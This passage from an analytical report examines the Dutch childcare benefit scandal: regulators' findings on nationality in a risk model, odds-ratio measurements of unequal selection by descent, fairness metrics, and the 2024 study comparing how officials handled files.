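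Indirect discrimination can be justified because almost any neutral rule affects some groups more than others. A check on parents who claim many hours of childcare will most affect whichever group works the longest hours, and a law without a justification test would forbid most such rules. In direct discrimination, the protected characteristic is itself a ground for the treatment, and the legislature has already decided in which few cases to allow that. Showing that the characteristic predicts errors or fraud is therefore no defence. The municipality could not have won its case by proving that some Somali claimants did live in England.

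In 2022 the Institute applied the test to the benefits office and concluded that the facts were sufficient for a presumption of indirect discrimination by race. A presumption is weaker than a finding, because the office could still prove that the differences had nothing to do with descent, or justify them, when the Institute ruled on individual complaints. The cabinet kept this option open in its response of November 2022, in which the Ministerie van Financiën doubted whether the Institute had taken enough account of the recipients' demographic make-up. The Institute's study measured effects without investigating their causes, and the Institute did not rule out direct discrimination in individual cases.

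This distinction had already come up in 2013, when, according to the ministry's letter of November 2021, the deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in the risk model. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. That conclusion is odd, since the indicator recorded whether an applicant was Dutch, and the Data Protection Authority reached a different one.

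### Three unlawful uses of nationality

The Authority started its investigation after a tip in April 2017 and published the results in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It found that the office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways, two of them discriminatory. In November 2021 it fined the Minister of Finance, who was legally responsible for the data, a total of €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

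| Use of nationality | Period | Why it was unnecessary | Discriminatory? | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Dutch citizens' other nationality on file | January 2014 to June 2020 | Dutch nationality was already enough for entitlement | No such finding | €750,000 |
| "Dutch nationality: yes/no" in the risk model | At least March 2016 to October 2018 | A less intrusive indicator was possible | Yes | €1,000,000 |
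| Searches in work on organised fraud | 2013 to February 2019 | The office could not show that nationality helped to detect fraud | Yes | €1,000,000 |

A public body may process personal data for a public task only as far as the task requires. The intrusion must be proportionate to the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The office needed some information about nationality, because childcare benefit is open only to Dutch citizens and to foreigners who live in the country lawfully, but the model's yes/no indicator did not show whether someone was entitled. The Authority pointed to a better indicator, which would have been positive for Dutch citizens, EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality, and anyone else with a valid residence permit.

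A weakness in this reasoning is that the proposed indicator concerns entitlement, while the model predicted errors of every kind. The proposed indicator would therefore not have captured the pattern of mistakes that staff had reported among non-Dutch applicants. Another agency might well raise this objection, but the Authority did not have to answer it, because the minister accepted its findings and conceded that the model's indicator had no proper, objective basis.

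To decide whether a use of nationality was discriminatory, the Authority checked four conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. The cases were sufficiently comparable in the relevant respects.
2. The office distinguished between them.
3. The distinction put someone at a disadvantage.
4. It had no reasonable and objective justification.

For the risk model, the disadvantage was a higher chance of manual review, and the Authority saw no justification for it, again because a less intrusive indicator was available. The Authority's test comes from human rights treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under this test, unlike the one in the General Equal Treatment Act, even direct discrimination by nationality can in principle be objectively justified, although the office had no defence under either.

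The fraud work included monthly overviews of applications by nationality, which the office began in July 2013 without any specific suspicion. The Ghanaian search that Amnesty cites was one of two searches by nationality in 2014. The Authority counted 6,074 people in that search, not 6,047, and 363 Bulgarians in the other. It regarded distinctions by nationality as suspect, so only very weighty reasons could justify them.

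These searches could include people who also had Dutch nationality. Someone with both Dutch and Ghanaian nationality therefore counted as Dutch in the risk model but as Ghanaian in the fraud investigators' searches. This difference may explain why some accounts, including Bouwmeester's, describe a second nationality as a risk indicator in the model.

The fines give only a rough idea of how serious the Authority thought each breach was. Its policy set a standard fine of €525,000 for this kind of breach, within a range of €300,000 to €750,000, and it raised all three fines to the maximum. It considered even the maximum too low for the two discriminatory uses, so it moved them up a category and imposed €1 million for each. Parents depended on the benefit and could not refuse to hand over their data, and the breaches were systematic and long-lasting. The Authority thought they had probably affected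 hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million. It also held against the minister that the head of the tax authority had wrongly told it in July 2017 that the office held no data on Dutch applicants' other nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. The office did not correct this until April 2019.

The Authority had no power to fine these breaches before 2016, and its finding on the risk model covers "at least" the period from March of that year. The model already used nationality before then, and an auditor should not record those earlier years as compliant just because no regulator ruled on them.

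The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Dutch data protection act on 25 May 2018, while these breaches were under way. The Authority found no material difference between the relevant provisions, so the norm stayed the same. In benefits law, the norm changed in October 2019 without a change in the statute.

### Nationality only, or race as well

According to the Human Rights Institute, the Authority concluded that the office had distinguished by nationality but not by race. The Institute disagreed. The question of race determined whether it could hear the complaints, because in social protection it can assess only distinctions by race.

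The two bodies were partly answering different questions. The Authority had to decide, among other things, whether the office was processing special categories of personal data, such as data revealing race or ethnic origin, which are subject to stricter rules. The Institute asked whom the office's methods affected. The entry "not Dutch" reveals little about a person's ethnic origin, yet a practice that relies on it may mainly affect people of foreign descent. The Institute accepts that its view does not undermine the Authority's analysis under data protection law.

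European case law gives the Institute some support. In *Biao v. Denmark* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Danish condition for bringing a foreign spouse into the country. People who had been Danish citizens for at least 28 years were exempt. The exemption did not mention ethnicity, and some people of foreign origin could benefit from it. The court still found indirect discrimination, because the exemption favoured citizens of Danish ethnic origin over those of other origins who had become Danish later in life. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director publicly refused to hire "allochtonen", a Dutch word for people with a foreign background. The EU's Court of Justice treated this as direct discrimination, although the word covers people of many different origins.

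Two later judgments of the same court support the opposite conclusion. *Jyske Finans* (2017) and *KV* (2021) concerned rules that treated citizens of the EU and of the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland, differently from everyone else. The court found no discrimination by race or ethnic origin in either case. Some lawyers infer that a rule discriminates by ethnic origin only if it disadvantages people of one particular origin, whereas "not Dutch" covers people of many origins.

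The Institute replies that its comparison between people of Dutch and foreign descent is closer to the one in *Feryn*. It adds that the EU directive on racial equality sets only a minimum and that the Dutch legislature deliberately went further. The Dutch Supreme Court also ruled in 2016 that insults and incitement to hatred against people of non-Dutch descent fall under "race" in criminal law. In the Institute's view, an office that uses nationality to predict behaviour is treating it as more than a fact about citizenship.

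These arguments are stronger for the office's methods as a whole than for the model's nationality indicator. The indicator put a Swede and a Ghanaian in the same broad category, much like the one in *Jyske Finans*. It also counted Dutch citizens of foreign descent as Dutch, while the Institute places many of them in the disadvantaged group. The search for Ghanaians is a much clearer case, even on the narrow reading of EU law, because it picked out one national origin and could include Dutch citizens.

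The government went further than the Authority when the ministry concluded in May 2022 that there had been institutional racism in this part of the office's supervision. That political acknowledgement does not decide how a court should apply the word "race" in the act. If the Institute is right, selecting parents by nationality can count as direct racial discrimination, for which there is almost no defence. Otherwise, the act offers no remedy for the indicator itself, and data protection law provides the clearest verdict on it.

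### Which norms allow a degree

Some of these norms permit no breach, so an auditor can record a yes or a no. Breaches include keeping data that the office did not need, using nationality in the model when a less intrusive indicator would do, and lacking an impact assessment. The model failed GDPR requirements of this kind because the office had not adequately described the privacy risks and the measures against them. Management did not adopt the assessment until March 2021, eight months after it had shut the model down. An auditor can also record a yes or a no for direct discrimination, but only after someone has settled whether the law protects the characteristic in that field.

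The profile can also record how many selections such a breach changed. The fines are a poor substitute for that number, because they depended on legal maximums and on the date from which the Authority could impose them.

Proportionality is a matter of degree. Reclaiming 150 times the real overpayment is worse than reclaiming twice the overpayment, but Article 3:4 doesn't specify a ratio at which a recovery becomes unlawful. An auditor can report the ratio and show how it varies between groups of parents, but a court has to decide at what point a recovery is unlawful.

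Indirect discrimination involves both a measurable difference between groups and a judgment about whether that difference is justified. The European courts accept statistics as evidence of the difference. An auditor can compute from the selection figures how much more often the office selected parents of foreign descent than parents of Dutch descent, but those figures do not include the office's reasons for the difference.

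## Measuring unequal selection by descent

The selection figures come from a study that the Human Rights Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) published in September 2022. The Institute had received several dozen complaints of discrimination since December 2020, and earlier investigations had found cases in which officials looked at nationality. It wanted to know whether these were isolated incidents or whether the office's methods generally affected parents of foreign descent more often. It asked for data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people), a year that stood out in the complaints, and in 2018 (664,036 people), the last full year before the court rulings of October 2019.

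The first set of data took about five months to arrive and the second took about as long, according to an English-language account on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The Institute's researchers worked on the office's laptops, inside its systems. The office's staff reviewed the code, but the Institute did not share its interpretation with them beforehand.

### Who counted as being of foreign descent

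The office held no record of anyone's descent, so the Institute inferred it from nationality and immigration. A parent counted as being of foreign descent if they had no Dutch nationality, had another nationality besides Dutch, or had immigrated after 1 January 1989. The Institute used that cutoff because the data on citizen service numbers went back no further. It compared the date each number was issued with the parent's date of birth, so that people who received a number at birth did not count as immigrants. All other parents counted as being of Dutch descent.

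The Institute included immigrants who had since become Dutch because others might still recognise them as foreign, for instance by their surname. By that reasoning, the grouping misses many people. A woman born in Rotterdam to Surinamese parents and a man who arrived as a child in 1980 both count as of Dutch descent if they now have only Dutch nationality, whatever their surnames. The grouping also puts Germans and Ghanaians together, so a very large gap for one origin can go unnoticed in the average.

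These omissions probably make the published gaps too small. If the office selected the missed parents more often than other parents in the Dutch group, counting them there raised that group's selection rate, which is the share of a group that a system selects for a check. The data also cover only people who received the benefit, so they leave out any parent whose first application stalled in review and who never received a payment.

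### From counts to odds ratios

For each process, the Institute sorted parents into a two-by-two table, by descent and by whether the process had selected them. A parent the risk model had selected six times in a year counted the same as one it had selected once. The Institute explained the method with a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Spanish domestic workers, whose special social security scheme did not include unemployment insurance.

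| | Special scheme | General scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17,171 | 8,101,899 |
| Women | 366,991 | 7,770,798 |

A chi-square test compares the number in each cell with the number expected if sex and scheme were unrelated. About 2.4% of all these workers were in the special scheme, so we would expect about 192,000 women there, but there were almost 367,000. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. The total here is 325,434, and any total above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

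The odds ratio measures the size of the difference, with 1 meaning no difference. The odds of being in the special scheme are 366,991 / 7,770,798 = 0.0472 for women and 17,171 / 8,101,899 = 0.0021 for men. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 22.3.

All the chi-square tests on the Dutch data were significant, with p-values below 0.001. That means little by itself, because with more than half a million people even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Weerts (2026) makes the same point about large datasets in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study by Eindhoven University of Technology for the Institute, and adds that the question is whether a difference matters in practice and in principle. The odds ratios are therefore more informative.

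Unlike a ratio of percentages, an odds ratio shows the same degree of disparity whether one compares the parents who were selected or those who were not. In 2014 the risk model selected 2.69% of parents of foreign descent, a rate roughly eight times as high as the 0.33% for parents of Dutch descent. But 97.31% of the first group and 99.67% of the second avoided selection, and the ratio of those figures is 0.98, which looks almost equal. The odds ratio is 8.39 for selection and its inverse, 1/8.39, for avoiding it. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline on employment law, compares groups by their rates of a favourable outcome and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The risk model would pass easily if avoiding a check counted as the favourable outcome. Weerts notes that the rule has no standing in Dutch law.

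The disadvantage is that people read an odds ratio as "so many times more often", as the Institute does. The two are close only for rare events. In 2014 the four kinds of check together reached 21.38% of parents of foreign descent and 11.03% of parents of Dutch descent. Parents of foreign descent were therefore checked 1.94 times as often, while the odds ratio is 2.19.

### The gaps in 2014 and 2018

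The Institute looked at four kinds of check, as well as the intent label and the fraud blacklist.

| Process | Dutch descent, 2014 | Foreign descent, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Dutch descent, 2018 | Foreign descent, 2018 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.74 |
| High-benefit rule | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 0.61% | 2.13% | 3.52 |
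| CAF investigations | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | – | – | – |
| Checks on the final award ("calculator") | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.69 | 17.82% | 21.17% | 1.19 |
| Intent label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 0.05% | 0.27% | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist (FSV) | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 1.27% | 4.77% | 3.90 |

Equinet calls the checks on the final award the "calculator", and the two odds ratios in that row are Equinet's. The Institute's report describes the gaps there as 1.6 and 1.19 times, which are ratios of percentages. The odds ratios calculated from the table's percentages are about 1.72 and 1.24. The corrected figures do not affect any conclusion, but an auditor comparing rows should use them.

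Every gap was smaller in 2018 than in 2014. For the risk model, the 95% confidence intervals run from 7.83 to 8.99 in 2014 and from 5.23 to 6.29 in 2018, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. CAF has the widest interval, from 14.06 to 18.42, because it involved few people. The office removed nationality from the model in October 2018, but yearly figures cannot show what difference that made because most of 2018 came before the change.

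The data for the last two rows are weaker. The office kept no standard record of the intent label, so the Institute searched officials' free-text notes, which may have produced both false matches and omissions. The blacklist figures count people who were on the list at any time, not only in the year in question. The Ministerie van Financiën objected that the Institute had not examined the descent of all 270,000 people on the list. The objection is fair for any claim about the whole list, but it does not affect the comparison among childcare benefit recipients.

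The process with the largest odds ratio was not the one that reached the most people. In 2014, the share of parents investigated by CAF was about one percentage point higher for parents of foreign descent than for other parents, while the share reached by checks on the final award was about six points higher. Ranked by this difference, the final-award checks come first and CAF comes last among the four kinds of check. But a final-award check could be as light as a letter asking for information, so neither the odds ratios nor these differences show which process did more harm.

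Combining the checks also hides how unequal selection by the risk model was. The overall odds ratio for 2014 was 2.19, far below the risk model's 8.39, because most of the checks concerned the final award. In 2018 the overall ratio was only 1.33. If an agency published only the combined figure, the figure would be accurate but would conceal the agency's most unequal process.

### Foreign nationals and dual nationals

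The Institute also published figures for subgroups of people of foreign descent. These figures differ in a way that the overall odds ratios do not show.

| Process, 2014 | Without Dutch nationality | With Dutch and another nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 3.83% | 1.43% |
| High-benefit rule | 2.14% | 2.33% |
| CAF investigations | 0.81% | 1.15% |
| Intent label | 2.08% | 2.84% |
| Fraud blacklist | 6.14% | 7.79% |

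Only the risk model selected foreign nationals more often than dual nationals. Its nationality indicator counted dual nationals as Dutch, whereas officials working on fraud could search by second nationality. The selection pattern is consistent with this difference, but that does not prove nationality caused the pattern.

In 2014, the model still selected dual nationals more often than Dutch parents without a second nationality (1.43% against 0.43%). The nationality indicator had the same value for both groups, so it cannot have caused this gap directly. Other inputs must have caused it, perhaps income, family circumstances or inputs that carried information about descent.

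The model could have selected unequally by descent by combining two of its inputs, a person's age and the "age" of their citizen service number, meaning the time since registration. Van der Linden, a lecturer in tax and technology at Tilburg University, illustrates this with invented data in the position paper *Risicoprofilering via nieuwe technologieën*. In the example, the two values are the same for someone who registered at birth, and their effects on the score cancel out. For someone who registered as an adult, they differ, and the score moves towards "incorrect". The Institute identified immigrants in almost the same way, by comparing the date of the number with the date of birth. The model could therefore have reconstructed much of the Institute's category even without the nationality indicator. Establishing whether it did would require checking the scorecards against data on descent.

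### Estimating the missing counts

The Institute did not publish how many people were in each cell of its tables. Apart from the total number of recipients, it gives only one count: 12,001 of the recipients in 2018 were on the blacklist. That is 1.81% of the total, which has to be a weighted average of 1.27% for Dutch descent and 4.77% for foreign descent. If *f* is the share of recipients of foreign descent, then

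1.27 × (1 − *f*) + 4.77 × *f* = 1.81

and *f* is about 0.154. That makes roughly 102,000 parents of foreign descent and 562,000 of Dutch descent. The table for the high-benefit rule in 2018 must then have looked approximately like this:

| | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign descent | 2,170 | 99,830 |
| Dutch descent | 3,430 | 558,570 |

These numbers give an odds ratio of 3.54, and rounding explains the difference from the published 3.52. Parents of foreign descent made up about 15% of recipients but 39% of those the rule selected. The same calculation for the risk model gives about 1,800 selected parents in 2018, around half of them of foreign descent.

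### The 25-point yardstick

Under EU case law, statistics can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination if a practice affects a considerably larger share of the disadvantaged group. The courts have not specified how much larger. The Institute worked from the high-benefit rule in 2018, whose odds ratio of 3.52 was the smallest apart from the final-award checks, and imagined a population with equal numbers of people of Dutch and foreign descent. It then calculated the share of foreign descent among those selected:

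share = OR / (OR + 1) = 3.52 / 4.52 = 0.78

Of every 100 people selected, 78 would be of foreign descent and 22 of Dutch descent. For CAF in 2014, the split would be 94 to 6. The Institute called even the 78 to 22 split a considerable difference. Equinet states the criterion behind this judgment, which is that the share must shift by more than 25 percentage points from 50%. The share equals OR / (OR + 1), so it exceeds 75% exactly when the odds ratio (OR) is greater than 3.

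The imagined population makes processes comparable, but readers can easily mistake its results for real ones. About 39% of the parents actually selected by the high-benefit rule were of foreign descent, compared with 78% in the imagined population, because parents of foreign descent made up a much smaller share of the real recipients.

The formula is also an approximation. With two groups of equal size, one group's true share of those selected is its selection rate divided by the sum of both groups' rates. Using the odds ratio instead overstates this share, and the error grows as selection becomes more common. The results below hold the odds ratio at 3.52.

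| Selection rate, comparison group | Selection rate, disadvantaged group | True share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61% | 2.1% | 78% |
| 10% | 28% | 74% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% |

If a system selects 10% of the comparison group, an odds ratio of 3.52 falls just short of the yardstick, although the formula still gives 78%. This does not change the Institute's results, because the processes that met the yardstick selected a small enough share of people. For a system that flags a large part of the population, an auditor should skip the odds ratio and check directly whether one group's selection rate is more than three times the other's.

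Neither the Institute nor Equinet explains why the limit is 25 points. At 20 points, the odds ratio would have to exceed 2.33, and the same processes would exceed the limit as at 25. At 30 points, it would have to exceed 4, and both the high-benefit rule and the blacklist would fall short in 2018. The results for the risk model, CAF and the intent label do not depend on this choice.

The difference in checks on the final award did not meet the yardstick in either year. For these checks, the Institute relied on another test in the case law, which accepts a smaller difference if it is persistent and fairly constant over a long period. This is the weakest part of its conclusion, because the Institute had data for only two years and the odds ratio fell from about 1.72 to 1.24 between them.

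Besides the ratios, the Institute took into account earlier investigations, the lighter burden of proof for complainants, and a finding by Statistics Netherlands that nearly half of the recognised victims were born abroad.

### Whether income or family form explains the gap

In its reply of November 2022, the ministry noted that Dutch people on low incomes and single people also had a higher chance of manual review. Such differences could produce a gap by descent. In an invented example, a rule that doesn't use descent selects 3% of low-income parents and 0.2% of other parents. If 60% of parents of foreign descent have a low income, compared with 10% of parents of Dutch descent, the rule selects 1.88% of the first group and 0.48% of the second. The odds ratio is nearly 4, well above the yardstick, even though parents with the same income have the same chance of selection.

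The objection is plausible for the actual system too. The parents the risk model selected had, on average, less than half the income of all recipients and were far less likely to have a partner. The high-benefit rule selected large awards, and parents on low incomes receive more benefit for the same childcare bill.

The Institute had already dealt with such explanations in its September report. Under the case law, complainants first have to show only that a practice affects one group more than another, not why. The office can explain the difference later, when it has to answer the individual complaints. This order makes sense because the office knows why it chose its criteria and parents do not. To rule out every alternative explanation first, parents would need data that only the office had.

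The Institute's argument is convincing as a matter of law, but it does not establish how much of the gap income explains, and an agency has to know that before it can repair its system. Even if income explained the gap, that would not automatically justify it. In the example, the office would still have to defend selecting parents by income when this predictably led it to check parents of foreign descent about four times as often.

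The Institute made what it called a first, rough check of other explanations by comparing parents within groups based on type of childcare, sex and number of children. In 2014, the odds ratios for all checks combined were 2.77 among parents who used childminders, 2.09 among those who used childcare centres and 1.75 among those who used both. They were 1.89 for men and 2.16 for women. They were 2.26 for parents with two children and 2.29 for those with more than two. The Institute concluded that these factors did not explain the gap.

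That conclusion holds for the combined checks, but it is weak evidence about the risk model. Final-award checks dominate the combined figures, so the gap in the model's selections could change a great deal within these groups without anyone noticing. The Institute also did not compare parents with the same income, benefit or family form, the factors the government had in mind as explanations.

The ministry added that the office could not reproduce the analysis because it held no information on ethnicity or descent. This objection is weak, since the tax authority had supplied the nationality data and the dates from which the Institute constructed its groups, and the office had reviewed the code. Internal notes to the state secretaries, Ministerie van Financiën's *Kabinetsreactie op het vooronderzoek van het College* (2022), show that officials considered leaving the statistical objections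 out of the reply. They worried that including them would prompt questions from others and shift the discussion. They planned to raise any objections in the individual cases instead, the first two of which were due in December 2022. By then, 70 people had asked for a ruling, and the office had promised to follow the rulings although they were not binding.

### Equal selection, equal errors and equal precision

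The Institute compared selection rates. Computer scientists call equal selection rates across groups demographic parity, and they have proposed many other measures of fairness. Two of these matter most for a system that looks for incorrect applications.

A system has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same across groups. The false positive rate is the share of correct applications that the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of incorrect applications that it misses. The system has equal precision if the same share of flagged applications is incorrect in each group.

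Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applications. Group A contains 100 incorrect applications and group B contains 200. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the incorrect applications and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect applications flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Correct applications flagged | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
| Selection rate | 170 of 1,000 = 17% | 240 of 1,000 = 24% |
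| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80 of 170 = 47% | 160 of 240 = 67% |

Three auditors can all calculate correctly and still reach different conclusions about this system. One who compares selection rates will conclude that it disadvantages group B. One who compares error rates will find no difference, because a parent with a correct application has a 10% chance of being checked in either group. One who compares precision will conclude that group A seems to have more reason to complain, because more than half of its checks turn out to be unnecessary.

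The office could equalise the selection rates by dropping 70 of group B's flags at random. It would then miss about 47 more incorrect applications, and a correct application would have a 7% chance of a check in group B but 10% in group A. Alternatively, it could flag 70 more applications from group A at random, about 68 of them correct. This would also equalise the rates, but it would burden group A without helping group B. Weerts warns that equalising error rates can have a similar effect, known as levelling down.

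No system that flags anyone could satisfy all three measures here, because the groups have different shares of incorrect applications. Let *p* be the share of incorrect applications in a group, *t* the share of them that the system flags, and *u* the share of correct applications that it flags. The selection rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*u*. If *t* and *u* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the selection rates can be equal only if *t* = *u*, which means that the system does no better than picking at random. Its precision then equals *p*, which differs between the groups.

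The example assumes that we know which applications are really incorrect. Suppose instead that group B also contains only 100 incorrect applications, and that officials wrongly recorded another 100 as incorrect because they read the conditions more strictly for that group. The flags stay the same, but 160 of group B's 900 correct applications are now flagged, a false positive rate of 18%, and precision in group B falls to 33%. The system seemed to have equal error rates, but it treats group B worse on every measure except the false negative rate, which is still equal.

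This matters for the Dutch model because its training label came from officials' decisions, under rules that counted a whole application as incorrect if a document was missing. Weerts also points out that an agency usually knows the outcome only for the people it has checked. To estimate error rates properly, it needs a random sample in which every application has the same chance of being checked. The Institute's data did not include the outcomes of the checks, so they cannot be used to calculate error rates or precision by descent. For the intent label, a later sample suggested that about 94% of the labels were unjustified, which gives an overall precision of around 6%.

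### How the measures fit the legal test

The Institute commissioned the Eindhoven study to find out how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. In its summary, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), the Institute welcomed the development of these measures but questioned whether they were enough to test for discrimination in the legal sense. Weerts drew on the research literature and interviews with 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and concluded that comparing groups partly overlaps with the legal test but can never replace a court's judgment.

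The measure that most closely matches indirect discrimination is conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates among people in a comparable situation. In Weerts's example, an employer's software selects more men than women, and the employer compares men and women with the same work experience. If the difference disappears, experience explains it, but the employer still has to show that the job requires that experience.

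To fit the law, such a comparison has to measure an outcome that is a disadvantage in the legal sense. Weerts considers selection for a check to be one by definition, even if no penalty follows, which supports the Institute's decision to measure selection. A higher risk score can also count, even if it stays below the cut-off. Other common statistics fit the law less well. Calibration, for instance, measures whether 30% of the applications with a score of 0.3 are incorrect, which does not directly show who is checked.

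The comparison group must also be the relevant population. In Weerts's example of fraud checks on small businesses in one sector, that is the sector, not the Netherlands as a whole. The Institute compared all recipients of childcare benefit, as the case law on indirect discrimination suggests. If an agency may choose which factors make people comparable, it can make almost any gap disappear, for example by comparing only people with the same risk score. This is a reason not to limit the comparison to parents with similar incomes or awards, although someone could argue that only they are in a comparable situation. That argument would bring the government's explanation into the first stage of the test.

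Different measures become relevant as the test proceeds.

| Legal question | Relevant measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice particularly affect one group? | Selection rates or error rates by group | Which groups the law protects and who is comparable |
| Is it suitable for its aim? | Precision, compared with a random sample of the same size | Whether the training label matches the aim |
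| Is it necessary? | Selection rates among comparable people, and the performance of alternatives | Whether the factor that explains the gap is relevant to the decision |
| Is it proportionate? | The size of the gap and the gain in errors found | How large a gap the gain can justify |

Whether the Dutch model was suitable depends on its purpose. Weerts observes that an algorithm meant to detect benefit fraud will not find more fraud if it actually predicts honest mistakes, however accurate it is. The risk model's label did not separate fraud from honest mistakes, so good precision would count in the model's favour only if its purpose was to prevent errors, as the office maintained.

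Under the necessity requirement, the office would also have to consider less discriminatory alternatives. According to Weerts, an alternative can be reasonable even if it costs slightly more or finds slightly fewer errors. An agency therefore cannot defend a model just by showing that it outperforms every other option. In the example with groups A and B, the office would have to consider whether a system with a smaller gap could find nearly as many incorrect applications.

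No measure can determine whether unequal selection is proportionate. Even how a result is presented can influence that decision. For example, a selection rate of 30% can be described as 5 percentage points higher than a rate of 25%, or as 20% higher. The people Weerts interviewed described judging proportionality as one of the hardest parts of their work, and several said that organisations should not leave it to developers.

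## Separating the model's effect from that of officials and the law

The selection figures show whom the benefits office checked, but not what happened to those parents afterwards. A high risk score led to a ruinous debt only if officials made several further decisions, based on their reading of benefits law. To attribute harm to the model, an auditor has to know how much each step contributed.

### From the score to the debt

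The main source for the later steps is *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), the study the benefits office sent to parliament in December 2024. It combines a sample of files with an earlier analysis of every application the model had selected. The findings below are for childcare benefit.

| Step | Who decided | What the records show |
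|---|---|---|
| Selection | The model, up to the number of files staff could handle | 2.69% of recipients of foreign descent and 0.33% of Dutch descent in 2014 |
| Request for information | An official | A letter in 448 of 600 sampled files, with no full reply in 221 |
| Reminder | An official | Sent in 71 of those 221 files |
| Decision on the benefit | An official, under the strict rules | Reduced or stopped in 60 to 70% of all selected applications |
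| Objection or request for revision | The parent, then the office | Made in 67 of 600 sampled files and successful in 46 |
| Collection | Officials applying the intent label | The label in 3,085 of 26,054 cases, or 12% |

The sample has equal numbers of files for each outcome, so its figures are only a rough guide to all selected applications.

Some of the harm came from officials not following the required procedure, rather than from the model or the strict law. If a parent did not answer the letter, the law required the office to send a reminder and let a new deadline pass before it stopped the benefit. Officials sent no reminder in 150 of the 221 sampled files without a full reply. In some work processes, they sent one but stopped the benefit at the same time.

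Parents had little chance of discovering how they had come under review. The Human Rights Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) points out in the summary of its 2022 study, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, that the office's decisions did not mention this and that administrative courts looked mainly at the written reasons for a decision.

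The Institute published figures by descent for selection, the intent label and the blacklist, but the 2024 study has none for the letters, reminders and decisions in between. A rough calculation suggests that the gap widened between selection and the intent label. In 2014 the office checked parents of foreign descent 1.9 times as often as other parents, but gave them the intent label 6.8 times as often. That is about 15 labels for every 100 checked parents of foreign descent, and about 4 for every 100 other parents checked.

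This is a reason not to assume that everyone fared equally once the office had selected them, but it does not prove that officials were prejudiced. The two groups went through different mixes of checks, and some labels may have followed from checks in other years. The office also gave the label by default above certain amounts, which low-income families with large benefits reached more easily.

### A comparison of 2,400 files

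The 2024 study tested whether officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them than when other checks had. The office compared 1,200 files from the model with 1,200 from other checks. Each group had 600 files about childcare benefit and 600 about rent benefit. The childcare comparison files came from the high-benefit rule. Each set of 600 contained 100 files from each of six categories: benefit stopped, cut by at least 45% (the average recovery), cut by less, unchanged, increased, and people whom the state had recognised as victims. Staff who had never handled files from the model recorded each step without judging it, and two outside professors supervised the work.

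The rent comparison failed because officials had only just checked the people in its files, so the office had sent a request for information in only 12 of the 600 files. The childcare comparison is more useful.

| Childcare benefit | Risk model | High-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone contact with the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Reminder after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
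| "Treat differently" flag after the review | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Blacklist entry within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| File passed to a fraud team or another supervision team | 5 of 600 | 2 of 600 |

The office concluded that there were no signs of harsher handling or of later adverse consequences. It acknowledged one difference, the "treat differently" flag, which sent every later application or change to manual review. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 samples. The flag also followed the outcome much more closely in files the model selected. Among parents whose benefit the office had stopped, 91 of 100 received the flag after selection by the model, compared with 51 of 100 under the high-benefit rule. Where the benefit stayed the same, the figures were 3 and 27. The office replied that the flag rarely led to a new request for evidence (7 of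 the 233 cases), which is a fair but limited point.

A more serious weakness is that the study sampled a fixed number of files for each outcome. It can therefore compare how officials reached an outcome, but not how often selection by the model led to a bad one. If officials had cut or stopped the benefit in 65% of the files the model selected but only 30% of the others, the sample would look the same as if the rates had been equal. The study also left the intent label out of the comparison because those data were in another system, although the label was among the most damaging consequences.

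The supervising professors, van Baaren and van der Heijden, added that officials may have been needlessly harsh in all the groups. They advised the office to find out what "harshness" consists of and what causes it. Equal treatment of two groups does not rule out that both were treated badly, and here the office had singled out the people in both groups.

The study does support the narrower claim that which of the two methods selected a file made little difference to how it was handled. Leaving aside the files chosen because they belonged to victims, 146 of 500 people in the model's sample and 145 of 500 in the other later became recognised victims, or 29% in each. The 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025 equal 6.6% of the number of recipients in 2018, and many more parents received the benefit at some point between 2005 and 2019. Selected parents were therefore at least four times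 as likely as recipients in general to become recognised victims.

Part of that difference may be due to the kind of parent the model selected. A better test, which the study did not attempt, would compare parents just above the monthly cut-off with parents just below it, who had almost the same score but did not get a review.

### Who the recognised victims were

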